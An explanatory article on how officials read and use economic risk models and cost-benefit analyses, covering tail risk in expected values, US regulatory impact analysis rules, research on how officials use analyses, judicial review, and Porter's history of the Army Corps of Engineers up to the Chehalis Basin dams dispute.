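# How policymakers and officials read and use economic risk models

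## How policymakers meet the numbers

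## What an economic risk model tells an official

An economic risk model quantifies what might go wrong and what a policy would change. Governments commission such models and receive many more from outside. A transport department may want to know how many crashes a limit on truckers' hours would prevent and what the limit would cost, while a treasury may want to know how much damage a flood might do. The agency heads, legislators, judges and others who act on the results have seldom built the models themselves. The United States has asked its agencies for such estimates since the 1970s, and much of the evidence on how officials use them comes from there.

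To build an economic risk model, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a money value, and picks a discount rate. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the analyst reduces future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones.

### One distribution and its summaries

Take a hazard with only three kinds of year.

| Loss in the year | Probability | Loss multiplied by probability |
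|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 90% | $0.9bn |
| $10bn | 9% | $0.9bn |
| $1,000bn | 1% | $10bn |
| **Expected value** | | **$11.8bn** |

The model's full result is the probability distribution in the three rows. Officials often see only a point estimate, a single figure given as the result, and the analyst can choose from several. The median is $1bn, since more than half of all years bring a loss of that size. The 95th percentile, the loss that at least 95 percent of years do not exceed, is $10bn. The expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is $11.8bn.

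The expected value is correct even though it is above the 95th percentile, because about 85 percent of it comes from the last row, which holds the improbable and extreme outcomes in the tail of the distribution. If the analyst deletes that row, perhaps because nobody has data on disasters of that size, the expected value falls to $1.8bn, while the median and the 95th percentile do not change. The expected value is also very sensitive to the probability in the last row. It rises to about $21.8bn if that probability is 2 percent instead of 1, with the difference taken from the ordinary years, and drops to about $2.8bn if it is 0.1 percent.

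Real models usually have more than three rows. Analysts commonly give each uncertain input a range of values, have a computer draw from those ranges at random, and repeat the calculation many times to produce a distribution of results. *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Dudley, Belzer and colleagues, 2017) recommends this technique, known as Monte Carlo simulation, to show readers how uncertain a result is. It adds that where data are missing, analysts can base the input ranges on formal expert judgments. A simulation can still miss rare, extreme outcomes. With only 100 draws, a simulation of the hazard above has a 37 percent chance of never drawing the catastrophic year, and its average would then be near $1.8bn.

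The summary an official should want depends on the decision. Dudley and colleagues call the expected value the most important one for a government that aims to be risk-neutral, meaning it treats an uncertain loss the same as a certain loss of its average size. A government willing to pay extra to avoid ruin would give even more weight to the last row.

Suppose a rule would cost $3bn a year and would turn every catastrophic year into an ordinary one. The expected loss would fall from $11.8bn to $1.81bn, an expected benefit of almost $10bn, or about $7bn net of the rule's cost. The median would still be $1bn and the 95th percentile would still be $10bn, so an official who had only those two figures would conclude that the rule costs $3bn and has no benefit.

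The discount rate can matter as much as the tail. If the year in question is fifty years away, the $11.8bn has a present value of $4.4bn at a discount rate of 2 percent and $0.4bn at 7 percent, even though the estimate of the hazard is the same.

### The rules for American agencies

When a federal agency writes a major rule, officials see the model's output in a regulatory impact analysis, where the agency estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives. The agency starts from a baseline, which is what it expects to happen without the rule, and counts only differences from that baseline as costs and benefits. According to Dudley and colleagues, a rule needs a full analysis if its impact is $100 million or more in a year, and there are 80 or more such rules in an average year.

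President Gerald Ford ordered the first of these analyses, called "inflation impact statements", in 1975, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis*. Ronald Reagan made the requirement more permanent in 1981 and assigned review of the analyses to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small White House office that had until then tracked paperwork. In 1993, Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, which kept most of the system and remains its legal basis.

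Under Clinton's order, an agency may adopt a rule only after concluding, with reasons, that the rule's benefits "justify" what it costs. The agency should choose the alternative with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. The order also directs agencies to weigh effects they can describe only in words. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) warns that net benefits in dollars can mislead when important effects have no dollar value.

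Circular A-4 is the manual for these analyses from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent. In the 2003 version, OMB directs agencies to give expected values and the distributions around them, where they have the information, and requires a quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with likely impacts above $1bn. An agency that followed those instructions for the hazard above would report the $11.8bn and the three rows behind it. The guidance is much less clear about what the agency should do if nobody can defend the 1 percent. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the 2003 guidance on that problem vague, and perhaps behind the state of the art even when it was new.

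OMB rewrote Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the new version lowered the discount rate to 2 percent, added guidance on how costs and benefits fall on different groups, and explained when agencies may count effects outside the United States. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) judges that these technical changes generally made the case for regulation look stronger than before.

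The new version applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). The Trump administration rescinded it on February 12, 2025, and reinstated the earlier text.

Nothing appears to have replaced the 2003 text since. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no new Circular A-4 up to June 24, 2026. OIRA issued guidance that July, but it concerned public engagement, according to *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations* (Petersen, 2026). The requirement itself still has critics. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpts an article in which Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center call for exempting tax and transfer rules from it.

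OIRA has nonetheless sped up its review of deregulatory actions. An October 2025 memorandum, M-25-36, cut the review from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for the repeal of rules that the administration considers plainly unlawful. Agencies should also presume that such actions do not trigger certain analytic requirements, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*. Stawasz objects in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* that only deregulation gets the faster review.

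The law firm Epstein Becker Green's summary, *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation Implications for Health Care*, lists uncertainty in the original rule's projections among the considerations that agencies can use to justify a repeal. Officials can therefore use a wide range around an old estimate as an argument for repeal, although the range alone doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low.

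In fiscal year 2025, OIRA also reviewed deregulatory actions from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which used to be outside Executive Order 12866. *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, reports this with approval. In April 2026, the Department of Transportation added a requirement to its own procedures that officials supply a cost-benefit analysis or explain why a rule does not warrant one, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). A negative result does not block a rule, but officials must give reasons for going ahead.

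### Who reads the analysis

Agency economists see the whole distribution because they produced it. The agency head, who has to make the decision, gets a document that can run to hundreds or even thousands of pages of dense technical writing, according to Dudley and colleagues. They wrote their guide for the officials who read these analyses because the existing manuals were all for the people who prepare them. They advise officials to distrust very precise figures and to ask which assumptions change the result most. In the three-row example, the assumption that changes it most is the 1 percent.

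OIRA's staff read the draft rule and its analysis together. According to the Mercatus Center, they do this both to give the president control over the agencies and to check the quality of the analysis. The center considers OIRA successful at the first but far less clearly so at the second, since many analyses still lack basic parts such as a list of alternatives. In its view, political considerations usually prevail when they conflict with analysis inside OIRA. This is a participant's judgment, since the center favors reforming the system, but the center wants agencies to do more analysis.

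Congress and the public are intended readers too. Dudley and colleagues see a tension here, because an agency head may have political reasons to prefer an option with lower net benefits, and the agency has to use the same document to inform the head privately and to defend the choice in public. Members of Congress also receive scores, the official estimates of a bill's effect on the federal budget.

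Agencies write the analysis knowing that judges will read it if someone challenges the rule, which partly explains its length. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023), a trade newsletter critical of agency estimates, cites courts that have blocked rules based on faulty estimates. Journalists read the document last and have the least time for it. The Mercatus Center observes that journalists and policymakers often focus most on the cost-benefit section, ahead of the sections that describe the problem and other ways the agency might solve it.

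### From the appendix to the press release

An estimate loses detail on its way to these readers. For the three-row hazard, the technical appendix would include the full table and the reasons for each probability. The executive summary might keep the expected value, the 95th percentile and a sentence about the catastrophic year. A press release has room for a headline number, the one figure that people repeat in summaries, speeches and news reports.

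Several accurate summaries of the same model's results would each leave a different impression. Officials who read "an expected loss of $11.8bn a year" may picture a typical year, but in nine years out of ten the loss is less than a tenth of that. "A typical loss of $1bn" omits the possibility of a disaster, while "losses of up to $1,000bn" omits that the chance of such a loss is one in a hundred.

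Press releases sometimes keep more of the detail. OMB's *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003) reported to Congress on 107 major rules from the previous ten years, and its executive summary put their quantified benefits at $146bn to $230bn a year. The press release presented $230bn as the top of a range and gave quantified costs as $36bn to $42bn. It also kept the word "quantified", so readers could see that the totals cover only the effects with numbers.

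That is one release, from the office that writes the rules on presentation, so it cannot show how often ranges last that long. A reader would also have learned less from these ranges than it seems, because they come without probabilities and nobody could work out an expected value from them. Subtracting costs from benefits gives a net figure anywhere between $104bn and $194bn, depending on which ends of the two ranges one pairs. In the same release OMB announced the 2003 Circular A-4, which called for more formal probability analysis of important rules where the science is uncertain.

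## What counts as using an analysis, and how often officials do

An official may read an estimate and do nothing with it, or quote it in a speech defending a rule she chose months earlier. People disagree about whether the speech counts as using the analysis. Figures on how often officials use economic analysis depend heavily on what counts as use, so this section starts with the definitions.

### Kinds of use

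Instrumental use means that an analysis changes a decision. For example, an agency tightens a limit or drops a requirement, and would not have done so without the analysis. Most people who call for evidence-based policy have this kind of use in mind.

Conceptual use is slower. The analysis changes how people think about a problem, and it may be impossible to trace any single decision to it. The American sociologist Carol Weiss made the idea well known in the 1970s, writing in a 1977 article that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. The deregulation of American airlines and trucking may be an example. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) lists it among the cases where economic analysis influenced policy, and the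 influence probably came more from a way of thinking about competition than from any one estimate.

In symbolic use, officials cite an analysis to support a position they already hold. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguishes two kinds. In legitimizing use, an organization commissions research mainly to look competent, and the findings hardly matter. In substantiating use, it wants findings that back a particular claim in a dispute. She expects instrumental use from organizations that gain their standing from results, and legitimizing use from those that gain it from statements and decisions. She studied the European Commission's work on immigration, where she thought symbolic use especially likely, so her case cannot show how common such use is elsewhere.

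Officials may also write an analysis only because they are required to. Dunlop, Maggetti and colleagues (2012), in *The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment*, call this perfunctory use. Unlike symbolic use, it is not meant to persuade anyone. One way to detect it is to see whether officials stop doing the analysis when the requirement is relaxed. According to research that Carrigan and colleagues cite, the Consumer Product Safety Commission stopped when Congress relaxed its benefit-cost requirements, because it believed it could then issue rules faster.

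### An analysis written after the decision

These definitions are harder to apply to a document that does several things. Suppose a transport minister has announced a limit on truckers' hours, and her department then has to write the analysis. Nobody will reconsider the limit, but the draft rule also requires every truck to carry a second recording device as a check on the first. The department's economist finds that the second device would cost $200m a year and catch almost no violations that the first one misses, so the department removes the requirement.

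It works better to label each choice separately than to put one label on the whole analysis. The test is whether the choice would have been the same without the analysis. Here, the department wrote the analysis because it had to, and the minister will quote it to defend a limit she had already chosen, which looks like compliance plus symbolic use. But without the analysis, the choice of device would have been different and the rule would have cost $200m a year more, which is a clear case of instrumental use.

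Real cases can be just as mixed. Dunlop, Radaelli and Russel (2010), in *What's an Impact Assessment to Do?*, the working paper behind the 2012 article, reviewed 32 case studies of impact assessments, the European counterpart of regulatory impact analyses. They allowed a case to fall into more than one category, and they counted three as both perfunctory or symbolic and as assessments from which officials learned something. One was a British assessment on landfill. Officials were trying to satisfy the guidelines, but the exercise also helped them "think through things". Another dealt with working time in transport. Much of it was educated guesswork, but having to produce estimates led officials to discuss how many drivers the policy would affect, a number the assessment had put too high.

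Much of the influence in the United States seems to be of this kind. OECD's *Political economy of cost-benefit analysis* summarizes a 2008 review of American health and safety rules by Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock. They found little sign that analysis stops rules that save lives at a very high cost. Where they could identify an influence, it was mostly on the details of an option the agency had already chosen. How much that influence matters depends on how much money those details involve.

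### What the European cases add up to

Dunlop and colleagues classed 17 of the 32 assessments as perfunctory or symbolic and 12 as instrumental, plus a thirteenth in which the learning was weak. They also counted 13 political cases, in which elected politicians used the assessment for their own purposes or steered it, and five in which it served as a forum for discussion with the people affected. Elsewhere in the paper, they find features of learning by the bureaucracy in 19 cases. So between 12 and 19 assessments had some instrumental use, depending on how much learning one requires.

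Some of the perfunctory cases are hard to defend, such as one in which Commission officials drafted a proposal and its assessment at the same time and adjusted both so that they would not contradict each other. Others are easier to excuse, such as that of British officials working on railway standards. The Cabinet Office wanted to know whether they should act at all, but they had to carry out an EU directive, so they could only usefully compare the costs of different ways of complying.

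Timing seems to matter a good deal. Twenty of the 32 assessments did not start early in the making of the policy. In this sample, officials learned in every case that combined an early start with outside experts, although more than half of the cases of learning lacked that combination. In the Commission's work on postal services, officials had a study with quantified results but chose not to dwell on the numbers in the final assessment, because they expected critics to attack the figures and wanted to discuss the substance. The researchers count this as learning, so an analysis can apparently be useful inside an agency even when the final assessment doesn't emphasize its numbers.

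The 2012 article, on 31 cases, concludes that instrumental use is "not so rare". Fritsch and Radaelli likewise find that impact assessment in the EU and the UK is more than perfunctory, but their evidence is its steadily improving quality, and even a good analysis can go unread. The European sample may also make the Commission look better than it usually is, because the assessments were among the first under a new system and several directors wanted theirs to serve as models of good practice.

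### Politicians choosing roads

Transport is a good field for studying how politicians use cost-benefit analyses, because governments calculate a ratio of benefits to costs for many transport projects. For *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Nyborg (1998) interviewed all 16 politicians who were on the Norwegian parliament's transport committee in spring 1993 about a national road plan.

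Most of the politicians found the ratio useful, but few seemed to rank projects by it. They used it to pick out projects that needed a closer political look. Even for that, they seemed to rely much more on information about local conflicts, according to *Some Norwegian politicians' use of cost-benefit analysis*, the working paper from the same interviews. Politicians on the left were the most skeptical of the method. Nyborg thinks the answers fit with rational politicians who disagree about what is good for society. If so, a single ratio could not have settled the choice of projects for all of them.

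Niek Mouter's *Dutch politicians' use of cost-benefit analysis* (2017) reports interviews with 28 politicians and 10 top civil servants. Politicians consulted the analyses when forming an opinion on a project, used them to support their arguments, and cited them to make their decisions look more rational. None said they relied on the analysis alone. They preferred conversations to reports, doubted that the analyses were impartial, and disagreed with some of the value judgments in the calculations. Mouter's companion interview study, *Dutch politicians' attitudes towards Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), found that politicians were favorable to the method as long as analysts applied it impartially, but that they complained it kills political debate.

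A Norwegian railway project illustrates the complaint about value judgments. In 2004 the transport ministry estimated the net benefit of a line between Kolbotn and Ski, near Oslo, at 1,179 million kroner with a discount rate of 5 percent and at minus 63 million with a rate of 7 percent. A politician who hears only that the line "fails" would not know that this result depends on someone's judgment about the discount rate.

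Jonas Eliasson and others (2015) examined whether benefit-cost ratios predict which transport projects go ahead in Sweden and Norway, rather than relying on what politicians say they do. Later researchers cite that work and a 2012 study as showing no correlation between political decisions and the analyses' results. That fits with the Norwegian interviews, since a politician who uses the ratio to decide which projects to argue about may well end up approving some poor ones. The finding doesn't show what civil servants did with the ratios before politicians became involved.

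### Inside the American agencies

For *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies*, Williams (2008) asked senior economists at seven departments and agencies how much influence they had and how much they should have. Williams had been a senior economist himself, at the Food and Drug Administration. On a scale from 1 (virtually no influence ever) to 10 (a large influence regularly), they rated their actual influence at about 5 on average and the influence they should have at about 7.5. The answers he prints average slightly higher, at 5.5 and 8, but the gap is the same.

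One economist answered 2 and another 10, so an average would describe economists' influence at few of these agencies. The sample was not random, and people who produce analyses may overrate them. Williams concedes that any group of specialists would probably want more influence than it has. Still, nobody he interviewed thought that the option with the greatest net benefits should automatically be chosen.

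Several of them explained the gap by describing agencies where new ideas were unwelcome and officials kept to precedent. One said managers count ten regulations a year as success and give no credit for deciding that eight of them were unnecessary. Another asked whether anything would change the decision-makers' minds. Williams adds from his own experience that many decision-makers either see no point in the analysis or want it only to support their decision and get the rule through OMB.

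Other evidence comes from what agencies write. For its Regulatory Report Card, the Mercatus Center had evaluators score the quality of agencies' analyses and whether agencies claimed, or appeared, to use them. The center's *Agency Analysis Rarely Used to Inform Regulatory Decisions* reports that agencies often fail to explain how the analysis informed the decision. Carrigan and colleagues, using the same data, report that agencies explained their use of the analysis for 53 of 126 rules, or 42 percent. That seems too high for "rarely". More importantly, the title implies that agencies didn't use an analysis if they didn't explain how, but an agency could have changed a rule because of its economists without saying so.

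Analysis has also clearly affected some rules. Richard Morgenstern, a former official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), edited a collection of case studies from the agency in 1997. Carrigan and colleagues cite it among several works that identify rules where analysis probably raised the benefits or lowered the costs. In one case, the EPA cut the amount of lead permitted in gasoline by about nine-tenths in 1985, after its economists estimated that the benefits would far exceed the costs. The estimates strengthened the case for a much stricter rule, even though some people regard cost-benefit analysis as a brake on regulation. But a collection of cases cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because editors do not choose their cases at random.

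Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, wrote in a 2013 article that its staff look closely at costs and benefits, especially for the most expensive rules, but that these are usually not the dominant issue in a review. He said the office spends much of its time collecting comments from other departments and getting the agency that drafted the rule to address them. Sunstein is one of the best-known supporters of cost-benefit analysis, so his view that it plays a modest part in the office's daily work deserves some weight. His account also suggests that instrumental use is more likely to be found earlier, inside the agency, before the draft reaches the White House.

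### Why nobody has a good number

Researchers can't tell directly whether an analysis changed a decision, because they never see the same decision made without it. They have to compare different decisions instead, which can overstate or understate the analysis's effect.

Suppose planners analyse ten proposed roads and drop the four whose costs exceed their benefits before any politician sees the list. The politicians then pick three of the remaining six because of local support. A researcher who compares the three roads they chose with the three they passed over may find no relation between the benefit-cost ratios and the choices. She would be right that the politicians ignored the analysis, but the planners had already used it to reject four of the ten roads.

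American data have the same gap. Williams mentions that Hahn and Tetlock found 14 of 95 rules likely to fail a benefit-cost test. Those 14 show that a bad result does not always stop a rule, but measuring the influence of analysis would also require knowing how many proposals agencies abandoned after seeing a bad result, and outsiders do not see those deliberations. Williams therefore argues that outsiders probably cannot measure economists' influence at all, and that Hahn and Tetlock were premature in calling the record unimpressive. He is right that the abandoned proposals are missing from the data, but they cannot count as evidence of influence until somebody finds them, and Hahn and Tetlock had already said that they could not rule out a large effect.

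The opposite error is to credit the analysis with a choice that officials would have made anyway. According to the OECD chapter, the World Bank's evaluators found higher returns on projects that had a cost-benefit analysis beforehand. The analysis may have improved the projects, or managers may have been more willing to analyze projects that already looked good. The evaluators acknowledged that it is hard to separate the effect of the analysis from other causes.

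Asking governments does not solve the problem. Boswell (2014) points out in *Why 'real' policy impact is so difficult to evidence* that governments like to publicize research that supports their claims or makes them look competent. They gain little by mentioning research that made them change a policy, and some would rather not mention it. They may therefore talk most about the research that influenced them least. Asking works even less well for conceptual use, because officials may not know where an idea came from.

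Two methods partly get around this. Experimenters can show officials different versions of the same numbers, though usually for hypothetical decisions. Researchers can also examine whether a particular figure made a difference to a real rule, as they have done with the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Neither method identifies the proposals that officials dropped early on.

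### Judges as readers

The order that requires American agencies to write these analyses also states that it creates no new grounds for judicial review. Judges still read the analyses, because courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary or capricious", and an agency's own numbers are good evidence of whether a rule is. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholders' nominees for company boards. *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State* (Chen, 2017) recounts that the court found too little evidence for the benefits the commission claimed. Critics replied that the judges had no legal basis for demanding quantified analysis. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), justices on both sides agreed that agencies should normally consider costs where the statute allows it.

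Judges sometimes side with those who want more regulation. Carrigan and colleagues report an earlier count of major appeals cases, in which courts rejected the challenge to the agency's analysis 57 percent of the time. When the agency lost, the court suggested in 56 percent of decisions that it had regulated too little. In Britain, Friends of the Earth went to court when the government suddenly withdrew a reporting requirement for companies after consulting only selected business groups. The government's own impact assessment helped the campaigners' case because it had shown that the requirement affected many others, and the government agreed to consult again.

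Carrigan and colleagues tested whether courts are less likely to overturn a rule when its analysis is better. They studied 126 major federal mandates and prohibitions that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later finalized. Courts overturned at least part of 23 of them, or 18 percent. Report Card evaluators scored the quality of the analyses from 0 to 20, and the average score was 10.67. The researchers estimated how a rule's chance of being overturned varied with its score, controlling for factors such as the number of public comments and what the statute required.

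Across all the rules, the quality of the analysis made no detectable difference to the chance of a rule being overturned. But among rules where the agency had explained how it used the analysis, each extra point of quality was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance of being overturned. An improvement of one standard deviation (2.84 points) was associated with a drop of 10.5 percentage points, which is large next to an average risk of 18 percent. When the agency had not explained its use of the analysis, quality again seemed not to matter.

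Better analysis went with a rule's survival only when the agency said it had relied on the analysis. If well-run agencies simply produced both good analyses and rules that survive, the same link should have appeared among rules whose agencies kept silent. Its absence makes the researchers' explanation more believable, which is that judges look hard at an analysis when the agency says it relied on it. The exact figures deserve less trust because they rest on only 23 losses, some of which may have had nothing to do with economics. The data also include several rules that set annual bag limits for hunting migratory birds, and any rule that nobody challenged counts as a survivor.

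The result gives agencies a reason to invest in good analysis if they also plan to explain how they used it. An agency with a very poor analysis is safer not explaining its use. The researchers could detect the added risk from explaining only at quality scores of 5 or below, about two standard deviations below the average, so it applies to few rules. Longer explanations in the published proposal were also associated with fewer losses, which gives agencies an incentive to write more.

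Congress can strengthen the incentive by writing more specific statutes. For *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Bull and Ellig (2018) read 33 appeals-court opinions and found that courts scrutinized an agency's analysis more closely when the statute listed the costs and benefits the agency must consider or told it which alternative to select. Agencies working under more specific statutes also produced better analyses and explained more fully how they used them. The finding about agencies comes from the same Report Card data as the study of court losses, so it is not independent support for that study.

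Agencies may improve their analyses to satisfy judges without making more instrumental use of them, that is, without relying on them more to make decisions. Some commentators think that agencies now write these documents mainly to defend rules in court, after making the decisions. The prospect of a lawsuit can also make the documents misleading to researchers. If a weak analysis did change a rule, the agency's lawyers have a reason to leave that out, and the Report Card would then wrongly show that the agency ignored its economists.

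## Numbers in place of trust

An agency that writes an analysis mainly for the judge who may read it wants protection from people who doubt its judgment. In his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that the need for such protection explains much of the demand for numbers in government. Hagendijk counts more than 40 reviews of the book and says that many reviewers liked it, though some despised it.

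### Porter's argument

Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that officials and experts have to use judgment, but outsiders accept someone's judgment only if they trust the person. An agency that faces rivals and strangers has to explain more than members of a close-knit group do, so its officials need decisions that do not look like their own. Calculation by fixed rules meets that need because, in principle, anyone who follows the rules gets the same answer. Demand for such calculation should therefore be strongest where officials are weak or under attack, which is not necessarily where knowledge is best.

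Porter's simplest example is income tax. A government could let expert "accountant-kings" decide what each citizen ought to pay, and Porter concedes that they might do a better job than the rules. But people would soon suspect them of favoritism, so tax authorities write volumes of regulations instead, even though nobody has shown that these divide the burden correctly.

Officials give up discretion in return for this protection. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the American accounting profession argued that standardized figures often mislead and that investors should rely on accountants' judgment. They largely lost, and the profession had to create its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Economists who do cost-benefit analysis are in a similar position. They have what Porter calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence":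 they have influence because people assume they are only following rules.

Porter's claim is narrower than his book's title suggests. He says that people count things for many reasons and that accountants would use numbers with or without distrust. He wants to explain why governments insist on uniform rules and discourage experts from saying what the numbers leave out. A counterexample would therefore be a secure institution that bound itself to rigid rules when nobody was pressing it to, not just one that does a lot of arithmetic.

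### How the Corps of Engineers lost its discretion

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds navigation and flood-control works. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted its figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, his chapter on the agency. The Corps had little need for standard methods. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not examine the calculations closely.

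Spending on rivers then grew. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) describes how Congress told the Corps in 1927 to study the country's major river basins, and how the Corps used rough estimates of benefits and costs to discipline its expanding program. According to a Cato Institute article, Congress had about 1,600 of these studies by 1935 and prepared a bill to build the projects the Corps recommended. Members then added many projects the Corps had never considered, and the resulting controversy killed the bill.

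In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress then declared that the federal government should take part in flood control if the benefits, "to whomsoever they accrue", exceed the estimated costs. From then on, the Corps had to find a benefit-cost ratio above one before Congress could authorize a flood-control project. Porter called the act a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". The test is stricter than the one for regulations, where benefits need only "justify" costs. The National Research Council objects to using the test as a strict decision rule because estimates are uncertain, some effects cannot be measured in money, and a ratio doesn't show who gains and who loses.

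In Porter's account, the act caused no abrupt change. The Corps still had loose methods, and its opponents forced it to spell them out. Electric utilities regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism, and railroads did not want the government to build competing waterways. Both sent representatives to previously friendly congressional hearings. The utilities argued that the Corps had exaggerated the value of its electricity by ignoring how demand varies over the day. The railroads made it explain how it predicted freight traffic and calculated the savings over other transport, and which interest rates it assumed. The companies won few of these fights, but afterward the Corps could hardly defend a figure by saying that its engineers had judged it reasonable.

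Other agencies did more damage. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the West, and both it and the Corps wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control was to decide which agency got the project. But each agency measured benefits in its own way. Suppose the Corps's method credited a dam with $6m a year from flood control and $4m from irrigation, while the Bureau's method gave $3m and $7m. Each agency could then have used its own figures to claim the project under the directive.

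A good deal of money was at stake. An interviewee in a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history recalls that local water users preferred the Corps because they would not have to pay for the water, whereas the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to uphold the federal reclamation laws. Congress backed the Corps, and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. By 1940 the process was out of control, and the two agencies fought openly for more than a decade.

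The agencies first tried to settle such feuds by negotiating a common method. When that failed, they had to justify their techniques by economic principles that none of them controlled, and they increasingly recruited academic economists to help. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, stresses that engineers practiced cost-benefit analysis before economists did. The Bureau of the Budget, the forerunner of OMB, supervised much of the standardizing and issued a circular on it in 1952. Further federal guidance followed in 1962, 1973 and 1983.

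The detailed rules came after the attacks, which supports Porter's explanation. But spending was also rising at the time, and the National Research Council attributes the pressure for accountability to growing budgets. The history of one agency cannot fully separate the two explanations. The Kings River case is probably the best evidence for Porter's, because larger budgets alone would not have required two agencies to measure benefits in the same way.

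### The French engineers

Porter contrasts the Corps with the state engineers of nineteenth-century France, who also came under pressure to turn their judgment into rules that others could apply. The French engineers resisted successfully. According to Hagendijk, Porter attributes their success to their being a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralized state.

Other historians' work is consistent with this account. *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power* traces the engineers' collective identity to the École Polytechnique, the state school founded in 1794. *Obvious Decisions* (2007) describes how, around 1800, the engineers discussed and adopted public works in their own assembly, and disagreed about whether and how to vote on the controversial Saint-Quentin canal. A body that settles disputes among colleagues in this way has less need for a ratio that outsiders can check.

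French engineers were certainly capable of economic calculations. *The engineer as judge* describes how they took up calculus and political economy toward the end of the eighteenth century, which allowed them to present themselves as impartial judges of the public interest. The National Academies' *Trends and Milestones in Corps History* notes that many early methods of the US Army Corps of Engineers drew on French engineering theory. Technical knowledge therefore cannot easily explain why the Corps ended up with binding rules and the French did not. The engineers' political standing is a plausible explanation, although France and the United States differed in many other ways.

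Nineteenth-century British actuaries, who calculated risks for insurers, resisted demands to make their criteria explicit, while American accountants later failed to resist such demands. Jerome Ravetz, reviewing Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology* ("In Numbers We Trust"), sees a weakness in Britain's informal, discretionary style. He blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to build a database of affected herds.

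### Trusting a number, a method or an institution

People can accept the same figure for different reasons. Suppose the Corps reports that a dam has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.3. A resident who takes the ratio as a fact about the dam trusts the number. An opponent of the dam who accepts the ratio because the rules left the Corps no discretion trusts the method. A senator who accepts it because Army engineers know about rivers trusts the institution, and would probably have accepted the recommendation without a ratio.

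The resident, the opponent and the senator react differently when something goes wrong. If a rival study gives 0.8, the resident has no way to choose between the two figures. The opponent can ask which study followed the rules, but will lose confidence if both did or if the rules turn out to favor builders. The senator may forgive an error or an unexplained exception, but probably won't forgive the engineers if evidence shows they knew the answer was wrong.

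Porter's *Trust in Numbers* is mostly about trust in a method as a substitute for trust in an institution. The Corps relied on its reputation until about 1940 and on its rules afterwards, while the French engineers could keep relying on their reputation. Some producers have both rules and reputation, and Congress relies on the Congressional Budget Office at least partly because of the office's standing.

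### The Chehalis Basin

The Chehalis River in southwestern Washington State floods regularly, and people there have argued for about a century over how to stop the flooding. Cost-benefit analysis has been part of the argument since the 1940s. The Cato Institute article, whose writers advised the local flood authority, uses the dispute to show what happens to the method outside universities.

For decades the Corps's rule kept dams out of the basin. A 1944 report found that building at the sites it favored would cost 153 percent of the benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.65, even with liberal allowances for irrigation and reduced pollution. When local governments asked again in 1966, no new dam site had a ratio above 0.4. The Corps's business was building large structures, so it had no obvious motive to understate these ratios.

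In December 2007 a flood caused about $166 million in damage, by one estimate, and closed part of Interstate 5, the main highway on the West Coast, for five days. The next year, 11 local governments formed a flood authority, which commissioned its own study. In February 2009 the study put the combined benefit-cost ratio for two dams at 2.02, and a version that looked at regional effects put it at 3.58. The study's presenter called the net benefits "incredible".

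The dams passed the test only because the study credited them with $300 million for removing the need to raise the highway. If the study counted this credit as a benefit, it must have been more than half of all the benefits, because removing it took the ratio from 2.02 to below 1. But it was unclear whether anyone would have raised the highway without a dam, so the credit may not have belonged in the baseline. The study also counted only construction and maintenance as costs, leaving out others such as trucking salmon around the dam.

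People then fought over the next study before it was written. The authority had planned to spend $480,000. After negotiating with the Confederated Tribes of the Chehalis Reservation, it agreed that the consultants could spend more than $250,000 only if they had found no "fatal flaws" by that point. They found none and received the rest. In April 2009 the authority also brokered a written agreement on what the later part of the study had to "prove". After the results came out in November, the two sides became more entrenched.

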